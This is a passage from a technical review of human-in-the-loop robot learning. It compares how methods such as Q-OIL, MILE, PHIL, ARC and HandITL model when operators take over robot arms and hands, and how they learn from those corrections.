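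Each comparison also comes from the developers of the competing method, who adapted HIL-SERL to their own robot. ReF-HIL's error ranges come from repeated tests of the final policies, not repeated training, so one unlucky training run could have a large effect on the results. Iavorskaia and colleagues repeated training three times and got very similar results each time, which makes their zeros more convincing.

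When less than an hour is available for training, the newer methods look like a better choice than HIL-SERL, and even HG-DAgger may be. HIL-SERL has a strong record on short, precise tasks when several hours are available. Its successful runs were also the fastest on all three of Res-HIL's insertion tasks, taking 2.0 to 2.7 seconds each compared with 2.7 to 6.0 for Res-HIL.

### Shortcuts that the operator would not have taken

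Letting a robot improve on its operator also lets it ignore how the operator wants the task done. The vent lid has to go in one edge first, because forcing it straight through the opening could damage the parts. HIL-SERL sometimes forced it, and would have scored 100% instead of 84% if those trials had counted as successes. Mo and colleagues saw a similar problem with the bell, which the robot should press from above. Without the preference signal, the robot tended to rush in and slide sideways near the button, which could tip the bell over.

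A policy trained by imitation is less likely to do this because nobody demonstrated it. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to rule it out. HIL-SERL collects extra examples when its reward classifier labels a failure as a success, but the classifier uses only the current camera images. Once the lid is in place, they may not show which edge went in first.

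## Q-OIL: when people intervene and how good their corrections are

Every method so far relies on an assumption about the operator. EIL and Sirius count the robot's last few actions before a takeover as mistakes. HG-DAgger is based on the idea that corrections are worth copying, and RLIF on the idea that the decision to step in is more reliable than the steering that follows. Researchers often test such methods with simulated operators built on similar assumptions. In November 2026, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared these assumptions with recordings of real takeovers. They then designed a learning method, Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning), to suit what they found.

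### Eight operators and a reference policy

Eight people with remote-control experience each supervised a simulated robot arm on three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The robot learned with HIL-SERL during the runs, so they saw it at every stage from clumsy to competent. Participants watched two camera views on a screen and steered the arm with a SpaceMouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the robot for about 40,000 of those steps.

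To judge what they did, the team trained a separate reference policy for each task until it stopped improving, along with a critic. The critic gives each situation a value $V^*(s)$. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the reference policy needs $d$ more steps to finish, then roughly

$$V^*(s)\approx\gamma^{d}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a robot 35 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.70, and one 69 steps away has a value of about 0.50. The value rises as the robot approaches the goal and stays flat when it makes no progress.

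### Takeovers follow lost progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the change in value over the preceding steps was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. They also compared individual actions by dividing the value of the robot's action by the value of the reference policy's action in the same situation. This ratio was nearly identical whether or not the operator intervened, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

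For example, a gripper might hover over a can for 30 steps. Each movement wastes one step and lowers the ratio only to 0.99, so no single action looks bad. After 30 steps, anyone watching can see that the robot is stuck.

In *ProgressFlip*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern on longer tasks, such as mixing a whiskey sour, where progress stalls or reverses before a takeover and resumes once the operator is steering. This only partly supports the Q-OIL finding, because they trained their progress model to give negative scores to the stretch before each takeover. Q-OIL's participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If those were their instructions, the instructions alone would produce some of this pattern in the Q-OIL data.

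People with less experience may intervene sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let them intervene once per recording by placing waypoints. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, citing cues such as stalling or a nearby obstacle. Participants who knew more about robots gave it more time to recover on its own. Only five of the 27 counted as experienced, and placing a waypoint is different from taking control of a robot arm, but the result is a reason not to assume that Q-OIL's eight operators are typical.

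People can also learn to step in earlier, which is the aim of PHIL, the subject of the next section.

### How good the corrections were

Teegavarapu and colleagues score a correction by how much longer the task would take because of it. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of steps to the goal if the robot carries out action $a$ and the reference policy does everything after that, and let $a^*$ be the reference policy's own choice. The score is

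$$\text{suboptimality}=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}.$$

A score of 1 is perfect. Operators' corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations.

The score depends heavily on how close the robot is to the goal, so it doesn't show that corrections made the task take three times as long. If the robot is two steps from the goal, one step in the wrong direction makes the task take four steps instead of two, which gives a score of 2. If it is 20 steps away, the same error makes the task take 22 steps instead of 20, which gives a score of 1.1. The critic also can't separate delay from risk. With $\gamma=0.99$, an action that halves the chance of success lowers the value as much as one that adds 69 steps.

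A second measure covers whole takeovers. For a takeover that lasts $k$ steps,

$$\text{progress}=\frac{1}{k}\log_\gamma\frac{V^*(s_t)}{V^*(s_{t+k})}.$$

If the operator steers for 20 steps and brings the robot from 60 steps from the goal to 50, progress is $10/20=0.5$, or half the pace of the reference policy. The operator was slower than the reference policy in 83.0% of takeovers, and in 30.1% the robot ended further from the goal than it began. In the other 70% or so, it ended no further away, which is some improvement because it had been moving away from the goal before the takeover.

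The team also compared each correction with what the robot would have done. Depending on the participant, the human's action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is a harsh test, because the robot's individual actions at these moments were about as good as usual and left little to improve on. Still, the result suggests that a policy gains little from copying each correction exactly.

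There is separate evidence that the quality of human control varies within a task. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, analysed 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging up a Chinese knot. People acted consistently while picking up the knot and inconsistently where the task demanded precision. Their method, SiLRI, allows for this by fitting an average action $\mu_\beta(s)$ and a spread $\sigma_\beta(s)$ to the operator's data, and then holding the policy to

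$$\lVert \pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\rVert\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s).$$

With $\kappa=1$, the policy can move up to 1 mm from the operator's average where the spread is 1 mm, and up to 5 mm where the spread is 5 mm. On real robots, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

### A different way of doing the task

Good actions can also look inconsistent when they come from a mix of strategies. In data from Teegavarapu and colleagues, the robot's final policy preferred other actions in situations where people had made corrections, and the critic rated its preferred actions at least as highly as the corrections. Both the people and the final policies succeeded in roughly 70% to 80% of attempts, so the team infers that they had settled on different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

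This matters for cloning because a policy that averages a left-hand and a right-hand grasp will drive the gripper into the middle of the object. The operator can't easily avoid the conflict, since nobody can see which strategy the robot is about to use. However, the evidence for separate strategies is indirect, because clumsier steering towards the same grasp would also get lower values.

All these scores come from a learned critic. If the reference policy learned to grasp from the right, its critic may undervalue a good grasp from the left. The critic is probably also least accurate in the awkward positions where takeovers begin, because a good policy seldom reaches them. That inaccuracy could explain part of the gap between corrections and demonstrations, and so could the SpaceMouse, given how people fared with it in the comparisons described earlier. The direction of the result seems believable,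 but the exact figures would probably change with another critic or controller.

### Predicting the next takeover

A simulated operator needs a rule for when to step in. The progress-based rule from the Q-OIL study looks at how much the value has changed over the last $k$ steps, $\Delta_t=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$, and compares the change with a threshold $\delta$. The probability of an intervention at step $t$ is then

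$$
P_t=
\begin{cases}
\alpha & \text{after a large enough loss } (\Delta_t<\delta),\\
\beta & \text{in all other cases } (\Delta_t\ge\delta).
\end{cases}
$$

The team fitted one set of parameters to all participants and tasks: $k=9$, $\delta=-0.158$, $\alpha=0.599$ and $\beta=0.377$. Suppose the robot drops a can and the value falls from 0.70 to 0.50 within nine steps. The change of −0.20 is below the threshold $\delta$, so the probability of an intervention is 60%. The probability is 38% if the robot hovers and the value stays at 0.70, or if it works perfectly and the value rises to 0.77, because neither change is below the threshold.

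The fitted rule therefore detects clear setbacks but doesn't distinguish hovering from smooth progress, even though the study describes people as responding to stalls. It also can't detect setbacks early in long tasks, because more than about 184 steps from the goal the value is below 0.158 and can't fall by that much.

RLIF's simulated operator instead compares the robot's next action with the operator's own, a rule that Luo and colleagues warned might not fully represent real people. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested both rules on human data that they had kept out of the fitting, together with a rule that intervenes at random at the same rate as people did. Scaled to 1,000 moments, of which about 84 were real interventions, the results work out as:

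| Rule | Interventions predicted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 7 |
| Robot's action worse than the operator's | 331 | 38 |
| Loss of progress | 290 | 51 |

The progress rule predicted the most interventions and had the highest share of correct predictions, but more than four in five of its predictions were still wrong. Lost progress makes a takeover more likely, but the rule leaves out much of what prompts people to step in.

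A simulated operator could still be useful if it showed which learning methods work best with real people. To test this, the team had four people train robots with six methods on two tasks, then repeated the comparison with each simulated operator. They ranked the methods by final success rate. The progress rule gave the same order as the real operators (a rank correlation of 1.0), but the other two rules did not.

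A rank correlation over only six methods is a coarse measure, since swapping two neighbours in the order would lower it only to 0.94. Two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time allowed, so the order at the bottom may not mean much. The experiment does show that the choice of simulated operator can determine which method looks good. HG-DAgger benefited from the action-based rule, while HIL-SERL did better with random interventions than with action-based ones.

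Zhu and colleagues' work on late takeovers contains another candidate. In Zhu and colleagues' rule, the operator steps in when the errors over a recent window add up to more than a threshold:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha,$$

where $c^*$ is the cost of each action in the operator's judgement and a distracted operator has a higher $\alpha$. If the cost is the time that an action wastes, this is close to a progress rule. A robot that gets only two steps closer to the goal in nine steps has wasted seven, whether one adds up the losses or looks at the total progress. Unlike the fitted rule with its fixed drop in value, however, this one would also react to hovering. Nobody has yet compared the two on the same takeovers.

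### MILE: stepping in on an expectation

MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning) uses a model of the operator to train the robot, and it outperformed IWR and Sirius when training started from weak policies. Korkmaz and Bıyık start from the fact that people have to step in before they see the robot's next action, so they must act on what they expect it to do. Their example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. Someone who expects the robot to hit the jar will probably take over, but is less likely to do so if the jar is plastic.

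MILE puts this into a *probit* rule, which turns a difference in value into a probability:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a_H)=\Phi\Bigl(Q(s,a_H)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi(s)}[Q(s,a)]-c\Bigr).$$

Here $a_H$ is what the person would do, $\hat\pi$ is their mental model of the robot, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. Suppose the person's action is worth 2, the effort is 1, and the person expects the robot's action to be worth 0.5 because it might break the glass. The probability of a takeover is then $\Phi(0.5)\approx 0.69$. With a plastic jar, the person might expect the robot's action to be worth 1.5, and the probability drops to $\Phi(-0.5)\approx 0.31$.

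The values $Q$ are unknown, and MILE avoids having to learn them. It assumes that people choose actions with a probability that grows exponentially with their value. It follows that

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=\ln\pi_H(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_H(a'\mid s),$$

so the probabilities in the person's own policy $\pi_H$ can replace the values in the rule. The policy in training stands in for $\pi_H$, and a second network learns the mental model. Training minimises

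$$J=\lambda J_{\text{when}}+(1-\lambda)J_{\text{how}},\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

$J_{\text{how}}$ is large if the policy gives the corrections a low probability, as in ordinary cloning. $J_{\text{when}}$ is large if the rule predicts takeovers at the wrong moments. When the operator lets the robot continue, $J_{\text{when}}$ is smaller if the policy rates the behaviour that the operator expected about as highly as its own choice. The policy can therefore learn from periods without takeovers, whereas in IWR and Sirius it would have to copy the robot's actions directly to do so.

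After 15 simulated episodes, MILE had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on all four test tasks. In two tasks with repeated rounds of one episode each, it matched the simulated expert within ten rounds and then surpassed it. But the simulated expert used MILE's own rule to decide when to step in, which gave MILE an advantage over the other methods. The test on a real arm, with a human using a game controller, is better evidence. After four rounds of three runs each, the arm fit an octagonal block through a hole in 80% of attempts with MILE, while the imitation methods used for comparison improved little.

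Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise the block task without telling them how often to intervene. The participants were in control about 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions more accurately than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a baseline that always predicted nobody would step in, which is right 60% to 70% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current situation, whereas people may wait to see whether a problem gets worse. The Q-OIL data show this pattern of waiting. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not include the probit rule in their prediction test, so there is no direct comparison between the two.

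### What an operator's silence is worth

MILE also assumes that operators have an accurate picture of the robot and that an operator who doesn't intervene is broadly satisfied. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested something close to this with 60 people. Each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and pushed the arm towards the right hole when they thought it necessary. Without help, the robot would have placed 75% of the shapes correctly for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

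People were more likely to intervene with the competent robot than with the weak one, whether or not it had made an error. They failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's errors, compared with 11.3% of the weak robot's, and interrupted 9.8% of its good placements, compared with 2.0% of the weak robot's. When the robot moved in a direct or easily readable way, they also stepped in about a second earlier with the competent one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better robot and miss more of its errors. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a poor one.

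So a lack of intervention may be least reliable as a sign of a good placement at the start of training, when the robot is weak. Of 100 placements by the weak robot, 75 would be errors, and people would miss about 8 of them. They would also leave about 25 good placements alone, so roughly a quarter of the placements they let pass would be errors. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. Wang and colleagues report quite different shares, 4.1% and 7.1%, which are hard to reconcile with their other figures.

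Their result also doesn't fit the common idea that operators become more tolerant as a robot improves, an assumption Zhu and colleagues built into their experiments. Both could be true, because Wang and colleagues' participants each saw a robot of constant ability, and nobody has tracked the same people's standards as a robot gets better.

### A bonus for the operator's actions

If corrections are useful but often mediocre, a robot should try what the operator did but remain free to learn something better. Q-OIL encourages this by adding a small bonus $b$ to the reward for each step under human control.

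A bonus for the steps an operator steers could teach the robot to make the mistakes that lead to takeovers. Suppose the bonus is $b=0.025$ per step and the operator steers for 20 steps after each mistake. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bonuses add up to about 0.46, nearly half the reward of 1 for finishing the task. An ordinary critic passes value back from each situation to the one before it, so some of this 0.46 can be credited to the mistake that led to the takeover.

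Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The *task critic* never sees the bonus, and the *optimistic critic* receives it for the current step only. Their training targets are

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_{\text{task}} &= r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),\\
y_{\text{opt}} &= r+b\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{human}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{human}}$ is 1 if the operator was in control and 0 otherwise. Both targets take the value of the next situation from the task critic. In the example, each of the operator's 20 actions gains 0.025, and the mistake before them gains nothing. The policy then looks for actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, and a weak cloning term, with a weight of 0.1, also pulls it towards the corrections.

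The team illustrated the difference on a 20-by-20 grid, where a program had to find its way to a goal with help from an unreliable expert. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the program had visited, and the program got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal. In the simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew.

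The separation doesn't solve the problem of overestimates from long rescues, which HIL-SERL warns about. These overestimates come from the task reward itself, and Q-OIL's task critic still passes that reward back in the usual way.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself. Training samples evenly from everything recorded so far, so steps with a bonus make up a smaller share as the robot needs less help. This may be slow. If the operator controlled 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps, the share is 20%, and after another 10,000 steps without any help it is still 10%. The cloning term has a fixed weight, so it doesn't fade.

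### Results with real operators and real robots

In the 48 simulated runs with four real operators, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger made some progress but fell behind, which the team attributes to its copying of poor corrections. RLIF had done very well with simulated experts in its developers' own tests, but those experts timed their interventions by the action-based rule.

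Q-OIL's advantage over other methods depended on the quality of the corrections. Its lead was largest when the simulated operators succeeded only about half the time. When the operator was a perfect expert, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive, so someone with a very skilled operator might gain little from using Q-OIL over simpler methods.

A real Franka arm learned to drop a pen in a bowl, undo a shirt button and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. It also completed 90% more tasks per 1,000 steps on average. But a single person supervised all the training. Each test had only 10 or 20 attempts, so the smallest gap in success rates could be one or two successes. Training was limited to about 10,000 steps, less than a third of what HIL-SERL needed to insert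 a memory card, so HIL-SERL's poor results here are weak evidence of how it would do with more time.

Finally, the team used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained VLA on two tasks for a two-armed robot with leader arms that follow its movements. In the first, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and put the bottle in. In the second, it had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. They first trained the VLA on 25 demonstrations per task, then froze it and learned small adjustments to its actions, as in Res-HIL. The comparison method was the same but without the bonus:

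| | Bottle in backpack | Pouring beans |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the bonus | 0% | 30% |
| Success with Q-OIL | 50% | 70% |
| Test attempts per method | 30 | 10 |
| Human control without the bonus | 25.2% | 23.8% |
| Human control with Q-OIL | 18.1% | 10.7% |

The gap of fifteen successes to none is too large to be chance variation between test trials, but the gap of seven to three could be. In both tasks, the two methods were much closer on the first stage (picking up the bottle or handing over the test tube), so the bonus seems to have helped most with the difficult part that followed. However, each method appears to have been trained only once, so a lucky training run could account for some of the difference.

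On the backpack task, the operator took over 36 times without the bonus and 17 times with Q-OIL. The share of steps under human control fell by much less, from 25.2% to 18.1%. If the runs were about equally long, the average takeover lasted about 50% longer with Q-OIL.

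## PHIL: correcting a robot before it makes a mistake

The operators in the Q-OIL study tended to step in after the robot had lost progress. They had little chance to act sooner, because a camera view doesn't show what the robot will do next. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* introduced PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop) in November 2026. PHIL shows the operator the robot's planned movement in a headset, so the operator can take over before the robot carries it out.

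### A forerunner in simulated driving

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tried a similar preview in a driving simulator and on two simulated arm tasks. Once a second, their software predicts where the car would go over the next ten steps if it kept repeating its current action, and draws this path on the screen. The person takes over with a game controller if the path leads to a crash.

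Their method, Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), also applies each correction to places the car has not reached yet. Suppose the policy is heading straight for a parked car and the person steers 5° left. HG-DAgger would store that steering for the car's current position only. PPL assumes that 5° left would also be better than straight ahead at the next $L$ positions on the predicted path. For each position $s$, with the person's action $a^+$ and the policy's action $a^-$, training minimises

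$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)\bigr),$$

which falls as the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to its own. Training also clones the corrections in the usual way.

A small $L$ covers few of the dangerous positions, but a large one extends the assumption too far, since 5° may be too little when the car is almost touching the obstacle. In the driving task, success peaked at $L=4$, or 0.4 seconds ahead.

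A real person supervised PPL for 10,000 training steps and was in control for 29% of them. The resulting policy succeeded in 76% of test drives. The best of the other methods reached 46% with 49% human control, and IWR reached 23%. Training took 12 minutes. Cai and colleagues did not test PPL on a physical robot.

### Seeing the next second and a half

PHIL brings the preview to a real Franka arm. The operator wears a Meta Quest 3 headset, which draws the planned paths of the two gripper tips in the actual workspace. One path is a blue trail and the other a red trail, and both darken towards the later positions. The gap between the trails shows whether the gripper will be open or closed. A flat screen would make it harder to judge whether a path leads to an object or passes behind it.

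The policy plans 30 actions (1.5 seconds of movement) at a time and replans every half second. The operator therefore sees between 1 and 1.5 seconds ahead, which leaves little time to spot a problem and react. Because the robot normally carries out only the first third of each plan before the next one replaces it, the operator may also object to a movement that the policy would have dropped anyway.

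The operator takes over by holding down a trigger on a handheld controller, and the arm then copies the hand's movement. Releasing the trigger immediately returns control to the policy. The headset keeps showing the policy's new plans during the takeover, so the operator can wait for a good one before releasing the trigger. With the other interfaces, the operator has to guess whether the policy will succeed.

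### From a takeover to a preference

During a takeover, the computer records the plans the policy would have followed and the actions the robot carries out. PHIL pairs each rejected plan, $A^-$, with the 30 actions executed from the same moment, $A^+$. In a two-second takeover that begins just as the policy makes a plan, the policy makes four plans, at steps 0, 10, 20 and 30. The operator lets go after seeing the last one, so PHIL treats it as accepted and keeps three pairs. The executed actions in the third pair run from step 20 to step 49, so the last ten come from the policy after it has regained control.

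PPL has to assume that a correction would suit a predicted position. PHIL avoids this assumption because both halves of a pair start from a situation the robot actually reached.

If $\ell_\theta(A,c)$ is the policy's usual imitation loss for a sequence of actions $A$ in a situation $c$, training minimises

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_\theta &= \ell_\theta(A^-,c)-\ell_\theta(A^+,c),\\
\mathcal{L} &= \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)\bigr],
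\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the loss for copying the original demonstrations. With $\beta=1$, a loss of 0.3 for the rejected plan and 0.5 for the correction gives a penalty of 0.80. If training reverses the two losses, the penalty drops to 0.60.

The penalty depends only on the difference between the losses, so training can also reduce it by making the rejected plan less likely without making the correction more likely. PHIL's only safeguard against this is copying the demonstrations. PPL clones the corrections as well. In a test with a simulated expert, its success rate fell from 81% to 4% when training used the preferences alone.

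### Early takeovers need the right learning rule

The PHIL team used four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot (putting a pot on the stove, the carrot in the pot and the lid on top) and putting a lemon in a drawer. They trained base policies on 3 to 30 demonstrations, then collected five episodes with early takeovers using the headset and five with ordinary takeovers without it. They tested each retrained policy in 25 trials.

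Averaged over all tasks and numbers of demonstrations, a diffusion policy (which turns random noise into a movement step by step) succeeded in 30.0% of trials before the corrections and 70.3% after training with PHIL. HG-DAgger reached 44.0%, and a policy that learned adjustments to the base policy's actions reached 51.0%. On three of the tasks, the team also tested X-VLA, a pretrained VLA. Its success rate rose from 31.6% to 57.8% with HG-DAgger and to 76.9% with PHIL.

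These comparisons mix two changes, because PHIL used the early takeovers and the baselines the late ones. The team separated them in a further test with the diffusion policy and the fewest demonstrations. These are the averages over the four tasks, or 100 trials per figure, where the base policy succeeded in 16%:

| Learning rule | Five late episodes | Five early episodes | Two early, three late |
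|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preferring them to the rejected plans (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Early takeovers barely helped a policy that only copied corrections, and the preference rule did slightly worse than copying when the takeovers were late. The gain came from combining early takeovers with the preference rule. However, copying from a mixture of early and late takeovers did almost as well as PHIL with early takeovers alone, and it needed the headset for only two of the five episodes. PHIL did much worse on the mixture, falling below the base policy on three of the four tasks. The team does not explain why, so testing for this problem would be sensible before using PHIL with old takeover recordings.

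### What a robot learns from late takeovers

A late takeover usually begins with backing out of a mistake, such as lifting the gripper away from a banana it has missed. A policy that copies this may also back out when nothing is wrong. PHIL counted these needless recoveries in 120 successful runs by policies trained on late takeovers and 120 by policies trained on early ones, all with HG-DAgger. There were 214 in the first group and 21 in the second. Policies trained on late takeovers made fewer needless recoveries when ordinary demonstrations made up more of their training data. On the banana task, the count in ten runs fell from 21 to 9 as the share of corrections fell from 23% to 11%.

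Early takeovers also keep the robot out of situations where it could break something. But the robot will still make mistakes when nobody is watching, and a policy trained only on early takeovers has had few examples of recovering from mistakes to learn from. This may be why copying worked best on the mixed data. However, Zhu and colleagues found that later takeovers made HG-DAgger steadily worse on the simulated humanoid, so late corrections are a poor substitute for early ones.

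A takeover can also come too early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TimelyDAgger* with a simulated robot that had to open a drawer and then grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. A program took over at a fixed step and completed the task, and every policy trained on the same number of the program's actions. The policies succeeded 42% of the time when the program took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80. With an immediate takeover, much of the data covers opening the drawer, which the policy could already do.

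A simulated operator who took over only on failure also did badly, producing a worse policy than full demonstrations did in 12 of 15 combinations of task and policy. The teams with leader arms found the opposite with human operators. However, the simulated operator never returned control, so each of its recordings ran to the end of the task. A PHIL operator who steps in too early can hand back control within a second or two and wastes much less data.

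Zhao and colleagues use the expert's behaviour to improve when a robot-gated system calls for help. If the expert's first movements undo what the robot has just done, the call came too late, and the system lowers its threshold for the next run. If the policy would have moved in nearly the same way as the expert, the call came too early, and the system raises the threshold.

### Takeovers that were not needed

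An operator who takes over early cannot be sure that the robot would have failed, and the PHIL experiments did not count unnecessary takeovers. They also did not measure the operator's workload. The headset itself may be a burden, since operators in the Maniformer team's study soon reported discomfort when wearing one.

The best evidence on unnecessary takeovers comes from people who had no preview. In the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, participants were more likely to interrupt a good placement by the competent robot than by the weak one. The competent robot also made fewer errors for them to correct. Based on the study's rates, about 23% of interventions with the competent robot were unnecessary, compared with less than 1% with the weak robot. Inexperienced operators may make more unnecessary takeovers, since novices in a study by Jiang and colleagues stepped in earlier than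 other participants.

The harm from an unnecessary takeover depends on the learning rule. Suppose the policy plans to grasp the lemon from the left, which would work, and the operator takes over to grasp it from the right. HG-DAgger adds the grasp from the right to the data. PHIL also marks the grasp from the left as worse, so training pushes the policy away from a workable plan.

*RESCUE* (2026) describes a way to check whether an intervention was worthwhile. The method saves the complete state of the robot and policy at points during a run, restores the state at which an alarm went off, and plays out each possible response. It then compares how likely each response is to complete the task and how much time it takes, including resets and retries. Applying this method to PHIL would show how many takeovers prevented a failure. This would be easiest in a simulator, because on a real robot somebody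 would have to put every object back exactly where it was.

### A gate trained on the moments before a takeover

PHIL relies on a person to foresee the robot's mistakes. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) instead train software to predict when a person would step in. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), leaves the base policy unchanged and adds a small learned adjustment to its actions, but only while a gate is open. They tested it on a humanoid robot's right arm, which had to stack trays, insert a marker into a narrow groove and stack cups.

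For each task, an operator supervised about 8 to 10 runs and used a SpaceMouse to nudge the arm when necessary. In ten new runs without an operator, a gate trained on the five recorded moments before each correction opened every time, while one trained on the moments during the corrections never opened.

The likely reason is that a correction changes what the robot senses. Suppose the arm drifts to the left of the groove and the operator nudges it back. During the correction, the arm is in positions that it reaches only with the operator's help. A gate trained to recognise those positions will not trigger when the robot is alone and keeps drifting. Just before the correction, the arm was drifting under the policy's control, as it would without an operator, so the gate needs to be trained on these moments. Sirius gives the same moments no weight because its policy would otherwise learn to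 copy them.

The gate opened at some point in all ten runs, but that doesn't show that it opened at the right times. On marker runs kept out of its training, it detected 17 of the 36 moments when a correction began. Its area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the share of its alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.137, compared with 0.037 for guessing. The gate was at least selective, staying open for 8.5% of the time in the marker task and 21.3% in the cup task. A false alarm also does little harm here because it interrupts nobody and leads only to a small adjustment.

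### Two or three directions of motion

The arm has seven joints, so a random search for better adjustments would have seven dimensions to cover. Singh and colleagues found that the operator's corrections used far fewer. If $r_i$ is the list of seven joint changes in correction sample $i$, they calculate

$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i r_i^{\top}$$

and take its leading eigenvectors, the combinations of joint movements that account for most of the corrections. Three combinations captured 97.3% of the squared size of the corrections for the trays. Two were enough for the marker (96.0%) and the cups (97.7%). This makes sense if an operator near the groove mostly pushes sideways and down, since each push moves the joints in a nearly fixed proportion. A task that goes wrong in many different places would probably need more directions.

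ARC then uses reinforcement learning to find adjustments within those directions. Each method had 12 trials per task:

| Task | Base policy | Copying the operator's adjustments | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying the operator's corrections made the robot worse at stacking trays, although ARC also had the advantage of two rounds of practice by itself. A copying policy confined to the same directions as ARC still made typical adjustments 3.7 times as large. When the adjustment along the main direction was more than trivial, the two moved the robot the same way only 38% of the time. The operator's corrections were therefore a good guide to when and along which lines the robot should adjust its movement, but a poor guide to how far or which way it should move along those lines.

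The gate also learns its timing from the operator. If the operator waits until the marker is jammed, the five moments before the correction already show a jammed marker. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the gate may vary with the person who trains it.

Some evidence suggests that people share enough habits for a model to predict when they will step in. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn a value that falls steadily until the person steps in. From the recent history of this value, a second model predicted the time left before the correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, versus about 1.2 seconds when the value came from comparing the corrected movement with the robot's plan. Predictions were about as accurate for people whose corrections were not in its training data. However,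 every run in the data contained a correction, and the model was given the correct target. It therefore had to predict only when a person would step in, while a gate on a working robot also has to predict whether anyone will.

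## HandITL: taking over a robot hand without dropping the object

PHIL's operators controlled a gripper, which can only open and close. A human-like robot hand has around 20 joints, and the operator has to take over all of them at once, usually with a glove that tracks their fingers. While the policy is in control, the operator's hand can be in any shape. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is half open, switching control directly to the operator makes the robot's fingers snap open, and the drill falls.

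*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) calls this a "gesture jump". Motors can align a leader arm with the robot but not a person's fingers, so the paper's method, HandITL, copies only how the operator's hand has moved since the takeover began.

### Measuring from the moment of takeover

Suppose the robot's index finger is bent 60° around the drill and the operator's is bent 20°. With an absolute mapping, the robot's finger straightens by 40° as soon as control switches. A relative mapping calculates the robot's angle as

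$$q_{\text{robot}}(t)=q_{\text{robot}}(t_0)+\bigl[q_{\text{glove}}(t)-q_{\text{glove}}(t_0)\bigr],$$

where $t_0$ is the moment of takeover. At that moment the bracket is zero, so the finger stays at 60°. If the operator then bends their finger to 30°, the robot's finger moves to 70° and grips more tightly.

The disadvantage is that the 40° difference lasts for the whole takeover. When the operator's finger is completely straight, the robot's is still bent at 40°. To open it further, the operator has to disengage, bend their own finger and engage again, much like clutching with a position-controlled arm.

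Adding up joint angles also doesn't account for where the fingertips end up. A robot's fingers have different proportions from a person's, so a movement that brings the operator's thumb and index finger together may leave a gap on the robot. HandITL therefore measures how the lines from the operator's wrist to each fingertip have changed since the takeover, and searches for robot joint angles that produce the same change, starting from the robot's existing grasp.

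The search balances four goals. The hand as a whole should follow the operator's movement, and the thumb and fingertips should meet accurately in a pinch. The fingers mustn't collide with each other, and the command shouldn't change abruptly from one step to the next.

### Gloves, pedals and two ways to share the arm

The team used a robot with 56 degrees of freedom: seven in each of its two Franka arms and 21 in each of its two hands. The operator wears motion-capture gloves with a Meta Quest controller on the back of each to track the wrists. Both hands are busy, so the operator starts a takeover with a foot pedal.

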